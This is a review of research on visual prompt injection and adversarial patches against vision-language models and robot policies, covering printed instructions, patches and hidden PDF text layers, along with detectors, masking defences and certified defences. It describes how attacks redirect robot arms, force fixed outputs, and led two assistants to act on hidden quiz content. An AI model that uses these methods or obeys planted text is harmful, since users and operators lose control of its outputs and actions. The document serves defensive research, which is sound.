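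Liu, Chen and Hu prepared the patches for the camera by simulating changes in lighting, camera movement and the bending of a patch on fabric. They then asked each model to classify the photographs, caption them and answer questions about them. The attacker's goal was to make the model respond with the same fixed sentence every time.

When the target text was a statement that the model didn't know, the models produced it exactly in 72–76% of trials, compared with 85–88% when the researchers added the patch digitally to one set of ordinary photographs. When the target was a threat to destroy the world, they produced it in 70–71% of trials, compared with 78–83% digitally. The threat is the more convincing test because a model might output the first response to an unclear photograph without an attack, but would hardly ever output a threat.

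Each patch began as an ordinary picture, such as one of a dog, and the optimisation could change each colour value by at most 16/255. The faint pattern still worked after printing, which is surprising because a printer and a camera can easily shift colours by more than that. The published rates are averages over all the photographs, so they do not show at which distances or angles the patch would fail. It would be useful for another team to repeat the experiment, preferably on current models.

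### Patches against robot policies

Much of the recent work on physical patches concerns vision-language-action models, which are robot policies such as OpenVLA that output movements instead of sentences. Many of these models build on VLMs, so attacks on them offer indirect evidence of how a patch in front of a camera can affect a VLM.

In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a printed patch to try to make a robot arm do a different task from the one its user requested. They had full access to the model, and adjusted the patch for perspective and for how the printer and camera reproduce colours. The user asked the arm to pick up a toy bee, while the attacker wanted it to pick up a watch. The arm picked up the bee in all 15 trials without a patch, but picked up the watch in 8 of 15 trials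 with the patch on a wall.

A patch made with an earlier method succeeded in 4 of 15 trials. With so few trials, the difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance. The true success rate of the more successful patch could be anywhere from about 30% to 75%.

In simulated tests, such a patch depended heavily on the attacker knowing the user's request and the exact model. Against a policy called InstructVLA, the best patch succeeded in 73% of trials with familiar arrangements of objects. The rate fell to 20% when the user phrased the same request differently, and to 12% on a closely related version of the model. A real attacker would rarely know the user's exact words, but the printed instructions in Ling and colleagues' study worked with many different requests.

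Attackers need less access if they only want the robot to fail. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, made a patch using one open policy and tried it on four others in a simulator. On average, those four completed 93–99% of their tasks without a patch, 76–92% with a random pattern of the same size, and 24–50% with the optimised patch. Most of the drop therefore came from the optimised pattern rather than from the presence of an unfamiliar square.

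The patch's position also mattered, as the robots completed 50–91% of their tasks when the same patch lay elsewhere on the table. Liu, Lin and colleagues also printed their patches and report that the printed patches disrupted a real robot, but the main text gives no success rates for that test.

In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) limited the attacker differently, allowing use of only the opening part of a robot's run. They report that the resulting patches still significantly reduced task success in simulation and on real robots.

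Patches may lose their effect when moved between real and simulated scenes. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Hijack*, optimised several older kinds of patch on pictures of real robots and tested them in a simulator. The robots failed 18–21% of their tasks with these patches, compared with about 13% without a patch and 23% with an ordinary picture of a robot arm.

Fu, Jiang and colleagues designed their own patch to make the model mistake it for the robot's arm, and it raised the failure rate to 64%. They did not print any patches, and an attacker who designed one in a simulator would have to make it work on a real camera.

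### How far the results can be compared

The table sets out the four printed tests with published success rates.

| Printed attack | What the attacker had | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions on everyday objects | The assistant's name | The target word appeared in the reply | 80–98% |
| Signs for a small robotic car | Queries to the model, and its task and instructions | The model ordered the car forward | 88–93% on GPT-4o, 42–54% on InternVL |
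| Patch in 100 photographs | Up to 10,000 queries | The reply matched a fixed sentence exactly | 70–76% |
| Patch near a robot arm | Full access to the model | The arm picked up the attacker's object | 53% |

Written words had higher success rates, but that does not prove they are more effective, because the models differed and an exact sentence is much harder to produce than a single word somewhere in a reply. The stronger argument for written words is that they needed less access and worked on commercial models, even when the attacker did not know the question.

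Burbano and colleagues tried to compare the two routes directly, but the comparison was not fair. They optimised a patch for the drone-landing task on LLaVA-1.6, with full access to the model, and added it digitally. A patch covering 5.5% of the picture raised the rate of unsafe choices from 0% to 10%, and one covering 64% raised it to 40%. However, they tested the signs on other models, and they optimised the patch only for the final answer, although the model described the scene step by step before choosing a roof. In *Image Hijacks*, a patch of similar size made a model write a whole sentence in 95% of trials, so a better-designed patch might have done much more. UC Santa Cruz's announcement lists a comparison with traditional adversarial attacks as future work.

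Most of the evidence for both routes, including Liang and colleagues' test of person-hiding patches, still comes from simulators or edited pictures. The real-world tests used small vehicles, a robot arm or sets of photographs, and the commercial models involved, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

These prototypes differ from a car on the road. Ling and colleagues note that VLMs are still too slow for many safety-critical controls, so driving-system developers mostly use them in supporting roles. Many automated vehicles also carry radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. These sensors could detect the obstacle in front of the small robotic car regardless of the text on a sign, but they could not show that a search drone was following the wrong police car.

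## How can each attack be detected or blocked?

People miss these attacks for different reasons. An adversarial patch is visible but may pass for decoration, while a full-image perturbation is usually too faint to see. A printed sign is easy to read but looks like any other sign. Hidden text in a document reaches only the software that extracts it.

### What people notice

In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) study patches that fool image classifiers. They describe earlier patches as easy for people to notice and report that their own, which blend into the picture, are very hard to see. The attack required full access to the classifier and control of the image file. A sticker in front of a camera would be harder to disguise.

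A person can also see a patch without suspecting it. In the driving simulations, the patches were on a billboard and a bus shelter's advertising panel, where people expect bright and meaningless patterns.

Words in an image raise even less suspicion. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (Wang, Zhao and Larson, 2025) considers a gatekeeper, a person or program that checks images before a model processes them. The gatekeeper can't block every image with text in it, because about half the images in LAION-2B, a large public collection of captioned web pictures, contain some. It may become suspicious if the same word appears on many unrelated images, but attacks that never repeated a word could still mislead CLIP.

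### A quiz with an invisible question

Looking at a page doesn't help if the software receives different text from what is displayed. A PDF can include a text layer, which programs use for searching, copying and reading aloud, and this layer can differ from the printed page. Howard (2026) tested this in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, using an algebra quiz with five questions and an optional challenge. A second version looked the same, but its text layer contained a sixth algebra problem.

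Howard gave each version of the quiz to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. With the ordinary version, both solved the five questions and the challenge. With the altered version, both also solved the sixth problem. Claude wrote that this problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and that it had included the answer for completeness. Codex wrote that it treated embedded notes to AI systems as content, not instructions, but it solved the problem anyway.

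The hidden text also asked the assistants to identify themselves and provide a cryptographic signature, and neither complied. Howard ran each assistant only once per version, so the experiment shows that hidden text can add to an assistant's work but not how often this happens.

A developer could avoid this problem by giving the model only a picture of the printed page. This would discard useful parts of the text layer, such as descriptions for blind readers, and would not stop attacks that use words visible in the picture. Another option is to compare the extracted text with the printed page and tell the user about any difference, as Claude did in its answer.

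### Which defence addresses which attack

Software defences differ in what they look for, so a defence against one route often has no effect on the other. The table lists the attacks that each kind of defence can in principle address.

| Defence | Optimised patch | Full-image perturbation | Readable words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text recognition followed by a filter | No | No | Commands, if the software can read them |
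| Making the encoder less sensitive to words | No | No | False labels, at some cost to reading |
| Finding and repairing a suspicious region | If the patch stands out | No | Possibly, but it may also remove useful text |
| Random masking and voting | Yes | Weak | Probably not |
| Masks that cover every possible position | Up to a size limit | No | Up to the same size limit |
| Training on attacked images | Patches like those in the training | If the training includes them | If the training includes them |
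| Ranking instructions by source | No | No | Commands, but not false labels |

### Detection rates and false alarms

A detector's *detection rate* is the share of attacks it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Neither figure means much without the other, because a detector that flagged everything would catch every attack.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both rates in *WAInjectBench*, a test of detectors for web agents (AI systems that browse and act on websites). They collected text and images from six published attacks, along with harmless posts, messages and web pages. One detector, PromptArmor, uses GPT-4o to check whether a passage of text contains a malicious instruction. Another uses GPT-4o to check whether an image is malicious. The table gives their detection rates, and the last column shows the results when an alarm from any of five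 image detectors counts as a detection.

| Attack | PromptArmor, on text | GPT-4o, on screenshots | Any of five detectors, on screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in posts | 60.7% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Instructions in added form fields | 91.9% | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| Deceptive pop-ups | 0.9% | 75.5% | 84.7% |
| Instructions in pop-ups, emails or messages | 54.8–95.6% | 93.8% | 95.2% |
| Faint changes to a product photograph | 0–40.4% | 0% | 12.0% |
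| Faint changes to a whole web page | – | 0% | 12.8% |
| *False alarms on harmless inputs* | 0.1% | 0.3% | 16.8% |

The detectors found readable instructions in a screenshot fairly easily but missed most faint optimised changes. For the altered product photographs, PromptArmor checked captions written by another model. It flagged 40.4% of the captions that contained an explicit instruction and none of the others. None of the six attacks used a plainly visible optimised patch, so the test doesn't show how well these detectors would find one.

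Combining the five image detectors raised the detection rates but caused far more false alarms. If one screenshot in 1,000 is malicious, the combined detectors would raise about 16,700 false alarms per 100,000 screenshots. Even if they caught all 100 attacks, only about one alarm in 170 would be real. GPT-4o alone would raise about 280 false alarms, though this estimate is rough because it is based on two false alarms in 722 harmless screenshots.

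False alarms also add up within a page. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that a combination of text detectors wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless posts and comments. A page in their collection had 6.7 of these on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a page is:

1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.7 ≈ 15.5%

An agent that abandoned every flagged page would therefore give up on about one harmless page in six.

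Some attackers will also change their wording once they know about a detector. When Liu, Wang and colleagues rewrote the malicious posts without explicit instructions, PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70% to 36%. (The first figure was 61% in their main results.)

### Reading the words and filtering them

Software can look for planted words in a photograph by extracting the text with optical character recognition (OCR) and passing it to a text filter, but either step can fail.

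OCR may miss words that the VLM can still process. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) reports claims by the security company DeepKeep that nearly invisible or distorted text got past OCR scanners but still influenced models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This is weak evidence because the report gives no success rates and relies on a company with a commercial interest in the problem. However, the claims are consistent with Cheng and colleagues' finding that VLMs could copy out instructions too faint for most people to see.

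The filter then has to recognise an attack in the extracted text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) re-tested text filters on two collections of attacks on AI agents. Four caught more than half of the injections in each collection, with almost no false alarms, and two caught more than 70%. The paper calls its detection rates upper bounds, because an attacker who knew the filter could lower them. It also found that changing only the format of harmless text changed the false-alarm rate.

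Two of the four filters were versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. When Liu, Wang and colleagues tested the larger version, it caught every instruction in an added form field but none in posts, emails or messages. A filter's detection rate on one collection of attacks is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another, especially if its developers trained it on attacks similar to those in the first.

A filter that looks for instructions is also unlikely to catch a false label. In the medical experiments, one wrong word on a photograph of a mole was enough to change the diagnosis, and such a word looks the same as a correct label.

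### Why deleting all text fails

Deleting every word from an image would block both written commands and misleading labels, but it would also stop a model from reading road signs, receipts, medicine packets and computer screens. *Read or Ignore?* (2025) measures this trade-off with pairs of images of the same scene. Each pair has one image with a question that requires reading the text and one in which the text is a distraction. Recent VLMs and existing defences could not handle both cases well. The paper's own defence trains a model on such examples to decide when text matters, and the trained model resisted misleading words without losing the ability to read.

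Other researchers have changed the image encoder. *Dyslexify* (2025) identifies the parts of CLIP's encoder that respond most to written words and suppresses them while the model is running, with no further training. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) applies a similar method to the encoders of several VLMs, which substantially improved their answers to questions about pictures with misleading text. Suppressing parts of the encoder may make a model worse at questions whose answers depend on the text, so a fair test has to include those questions too.

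*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an image encoder that takes an instruction about what to extract. When photographs had a sticker naming the wrong object, ordinary encoders identified the real object 48% of the time. Telling the new encoder to ignore the text improved its accuracy, and a different instruction made it extract the text instead.

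This approach is useful if the developer knows in advance whether a task requires reading. It is less useful for a car that must obey a real road-closure sign and ignore a planted one on the same street.

### Finding a patch

Patch detectors usually look for a compact region that affects the model's output unusually strongly or has unusually irregular pixels. They then blank out the region or fill it with plausible background. Dutta and Zhang point out that many of these methods depend on the patch standing out. Their blended patches got past several of them, so a patch that people can't see may also be harder for software to find.

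*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* illustrates how much a defence can depend on locating the patch. Without a defence, the paper's patch made a model misclassify infrared images in 94% of trials. An image-repair method lowered this to 45% when it had no information about the patch's position, and to 25% when it was given the position.

False alarms matter here too, because a stop sign or a face can also be compact and strongly influence the answer. A system that automatically painted over such regions could remove what the user was asking about.

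*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) presents a detector for robot policies that looks for parts of the picture that resemble the robot but don't fit where the robot should be. It is therefore well suited to patches that imitate a robot's arm, like those in *VLA-Hijack*. To limit false alarms, its developers added harmless patches of random noise to ordinary pictures and chose an alarm threshold that fewer than 5% of these pictures exceeded. They used no real attacks, so the threshold isn't fitted to a particular kind of patch.

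A faint perturbation can cover the whole image, leaving no distinct patch for a detector to locate. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, instead compare the image with a large set of general text descriptions. An attacked image may have a plausible best match but an unusual pattern of matches to the other descriptions. A small classifier checks this pattern and how much it changes when the image is altered slightly. The researchers tested the method on CLIP-style models, including against attackers who knew about the detector, and recommend it as an additional signal.

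### Masking and voting

*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes SmoothVLM, a defence that works without finding the patch. SmoothVLM makes several copies of an image, turns randomly chosen pixels black in each, and runs the VLM on every copy. A second language model judges whether each reply carries out the attack, and SmoothVLM returns a reply from the majority. An optimised patch depends on precise combinations of pixels, so random gaps should damage it more than they damage the rest of the picture.

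Suppose that an attack succeeds on each copy with probability p. With 11 copies, the attack wins the vote if it succeeds on at least six:

P(attack wins) = Σ C(11, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 6 to 11

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of 11. The results are:

- for p = 0.2, the attack wins about 1.2% of the time;
- for p = 0.5, it wins 50% of the time;
- for p = 0.6, it wins about 75% of the time.

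Voting therefore helps the defender when p is below 0.5 and helps the attacker when p is above it.

This calculation applies to one picture at a time, because p can vary between pictures. An average success rate of 20% could mean that the attack always succeeds on one picture in five and never on the others. In that case, voting would make no difference.

The model can also make the same error on several copies of a picture, even when the error has nothing to do with the attacker's target. *VALD* (2026), a later defence that combines the answers from several altered copies, gives an example with a very noisy picture of two motorcycles. The model described three motorcycles in most of the copies, and the final caption did too.

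Sun and colleagues tested SmoothVLM on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, using 300 images with patches that worked on the undefended model. The defence lowered the attack success rate to between 0% and 5%. It also recovered 67.3–95.0% of the benign content, as judged by a language model that compared the defended reply with the reply to the original picture. In the worst case, about a third of the content was therefore still wrong or missing. When they masked few pixels and used few copies, many replies matched neither the attacker's target nor the original reply.

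The experiment's judge also decided whether a reply carried out the attack by comparing it with the attacker's target text, which a real defender would not have. A practical version might group similar replies and choose the largest group, but its results could differ.

Sun and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack by optimising patches to work under random masking, but these patches rarely succeeded. The researchers argue that controlling a whole series of words is too hard when the pixels keep changing, and that the extra computation makes the attack impractical. A more patient attacker might still succeed. The moving patches in *Image Hijacks*, for example, still worked under heavy random noise.

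With ten copies, the VLM has to run ten times for each image. The defence took just under a minute per image, including the time for the judge, a language model with 30 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues compare this favourably with the 30 minutes needed to make a patch. But an attacker can reuse one patch, while the defender has to run the defence on every image, including the harmless ones.

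### Would readable words survive masking?

Sun and colleagues tested only optimised patches. Readable words would probably survive, because people can still read a sign with a fifth of its pixels missing, and VLMs probably can too. In the Cisco experiments, moderate blur had little effect on how often Mistral followed harmful instructions in an image.

If the words are still legible after masking, voting can make the injection more likely to succeed. An instruction that succeeded on each copy with probability 0.9 would win a majority vote of 11 copies more than 99.9% of the time. Masking enough pixels to make the words illegible would also hide other small details, including any text the user wants to read.

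Sun and colleagues acknowledge that full-image perturbations are a weakness too. JailGuard, a related detector, flags an image when a model's answers differ too much between altered copies of it. In Liu, Wang and colleagues' test, it flagged 6.8% of malicious images and 4.5% of harmless ones, little better than flagging at random.

### Defences with a guarantee

Even if a defence stops every patch in a test, someone may later make a better patch. A *certified* defence comes with a proof that covers every attack within a stated limit. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026) developed one for robot policies in *CertVLA*. They use a set of square masks, arranged so that at least one of them completely covers any patch up to a given size, wherever it is. At each decision, the defence works as follows:

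1. Cover part of the picture with one mask and compute the robot's next movements.
2. Add each mask in the set as a second mask, one at a time, and compute the movements again.
3. If no second mask changes the movements much, use the movements from step 1 and certify the decision.
4. Otherwise, repeat the process with a different first mask.

One of the second masks must hide the patch completely. So if the movements stay nearly the same under every second mask, they must be close to movements the patch could not have influenced. This reasoning doesn't depend on what the patch looks like or how the attacker made it. It applies even to a small sign with written instructions, and to an attacker who knows the defence and moves the patch between decisions.

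The guarantee does not cover a full-image perturbation, several separate patches, or a patch that exceeds the size limit in any protected camera view. It also does not ensure that the robot will complete its task. A mask might hide the cup the robot is supposed to pick up, and the robot could then make consistent but useless movements.

In simulated patch attacks on four policies, the robots completed an average of 84–94% of their tasks with the defence. They completed 62–94% with every decision certified. A real robot arm did less well:

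| Test on the real arm | Tasks completed out of 10 |
|---|---|
| No patch | 9 |
| Patch, no defence | 4 |
| Patch, with the defence | 6 |
| Patch, with every decision certified | 3 |

With only ten trials, the improvement from four to six could easily be due to chance. If no choice of masks passes the check, the robot still acts on the best candidate, which is why it completed some tasks without a full certificate.

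The check can also fail when there is no attack. Lu and colleagues chose the permitted difference between movements by running the policies without patches, and for their main results they let up to half of those runs fail the check. A looser limit would certify more runs, but each certificate would allow movements further from the patch-free ones.

The defence also takes a lot of computation. With the 64 masks used in one of Lu and colleagues' tests, certifying a decision takes about 65 runs of the policy if the first mask passes, and could take more than 4,000 if most masks almost pass. Lu and colleagues reduce the computation by rejecting a first mask as soon as one second mask changes the movements too much.

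The method extends PatchCleanser, an earlier certified defence for image classifiers that only has to check whether two labels are identical. A VLM's written answers are harder to compare, because two correct descriptions can use different words. The answer to a question about a small detail may also change when a mask hides that detail.

Sun and colleagues call SmoothVLM certified as well, but their proof is weaker because it relies on an estimate of the probability that masking will defeat a given patch. They based that estimate on patches they had made, and the probability could be lower for a new kind of patch.

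### When removing the patch comes too late

Even a perfect patch detector may not undo the damage a patch has already done. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) let a patch mislead a simulated robot for a short time, removed it, and checked whether the robot could still finish its task in the remaining time. Five blocks of movements under the patch's influence, or about two seconds, were enough to prevent most recoveries.

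The researchers compared the attack with less harmful disturbances: a patch of random colours in the same place, errors as large as the attack's but in random directions, and errors of the same size that kept pushing the robot in one direction. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot recovered after five blocks, on two sets of tasks.

| Disturbance before removal | Longer tasks | Goal-based tasks |
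|---|---|---|
| Optimised patch | 36.2% | 39.3% |
| Errors of the same size, in one direction | 87.0% | 85.4% |
| Errors of the same size, in random directions | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Random patch | 95.7% | 93.3% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

The size and steady direction of the errors therefore don't fully explain why the optimised patch was harmful, and the experiment doesn't identify what else contributed. Every failed run timed out and no object left the workspace, so the robots had mostly reached awkward positions rather than caused permanent damage.

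Wu and colleagues then tested additional training on attacked images. This time the patch stayed in view, and the retrained policy took over after a delay. On the longer tasks, the robot recovered in 47% of runs if the retrained policy took over after one block of movements, but only 21% if it took over after five. With the original policy, it recovered in 8%. The length of the delay made more difference than which of three kinds of training the policy received.

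All these results come from simulations with one family of patches. A VLM that writes text may have a similar problem, because each word it writes depends on the words before it. If a false description is already in the conversation, removing the patch from the next image will not remove the description.

### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, developers show a model attacked images together with the correct answers, so that it learns to give those answers despite the attack. They can train the whole model this way or only its image encoder. Training only the encoder is attractive because many VLMs use the same one, but it would protect only against attacks on the visual features. Westerhoff and colleagues also found with sticky notes that a better encoder does not always produce a more robust VLM.

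*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* shows that training a model on adversarial patches can protect it much less against an attacker who adapts. The paper trained an infrared model on pictures containing its patches by adjusting a small set of added weights, which cut the original patch's success rate from 94% to 15%. A new patch optimised against the trained model succeeded in 78% of trials. The training had mostly taught the model to handle one family of patches, and the new optimisation found another that worked.

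Wu and colleagues ran a somewhat harder test with patches they had not used in training. Training still helped, but they had optimised these patches against the original policy, not the trained one. The test therefore shows that training protects against similar patches, but not whether the protection would survive an adaptive attack. Ordinary image changes, such as altered colours, gave no protection.

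### Ranking instructions by source

Developers can also train a model to prioritize instructions by their source, as in OpenAI's chain of command. The training examples include conflicts, such as a user asking for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction to do something else. The model earns a reward for writing the summary and ignoring the instruction in the page.

This defence applies to commands in documents and pictures, but it depends on the model correctly identifying their source. Ye and colleagues found that models often judge the source by the style of the text. Telling the model to ignore any text in the image is simpler, but it was only partly effective in Cheng and colleagues' test.

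Ranking instructions helps less against a false label, because the label doesn't contain an instruction. For example, text on a surgical video saying that there is no bleeding is only a claim, which the model has to check against the picture. Ranking also doesn't help when an optimised patch has corrupted the visual features, because the model may follow the user's request perfectly and still describe the wrong object.

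An injected instruction can be harder to reject when it looks like part of the user's own request. In Howard's quiz, both assistants left the hidden requests about identity and signatures unanswered, as a model that ranks instructions well should. But the user had asked for a complete answer sheet, so solving the hidden sixth problem looked like part of the task. To leave it out, the assistants would have had to work out that the user meant only the quiz on the printed page.
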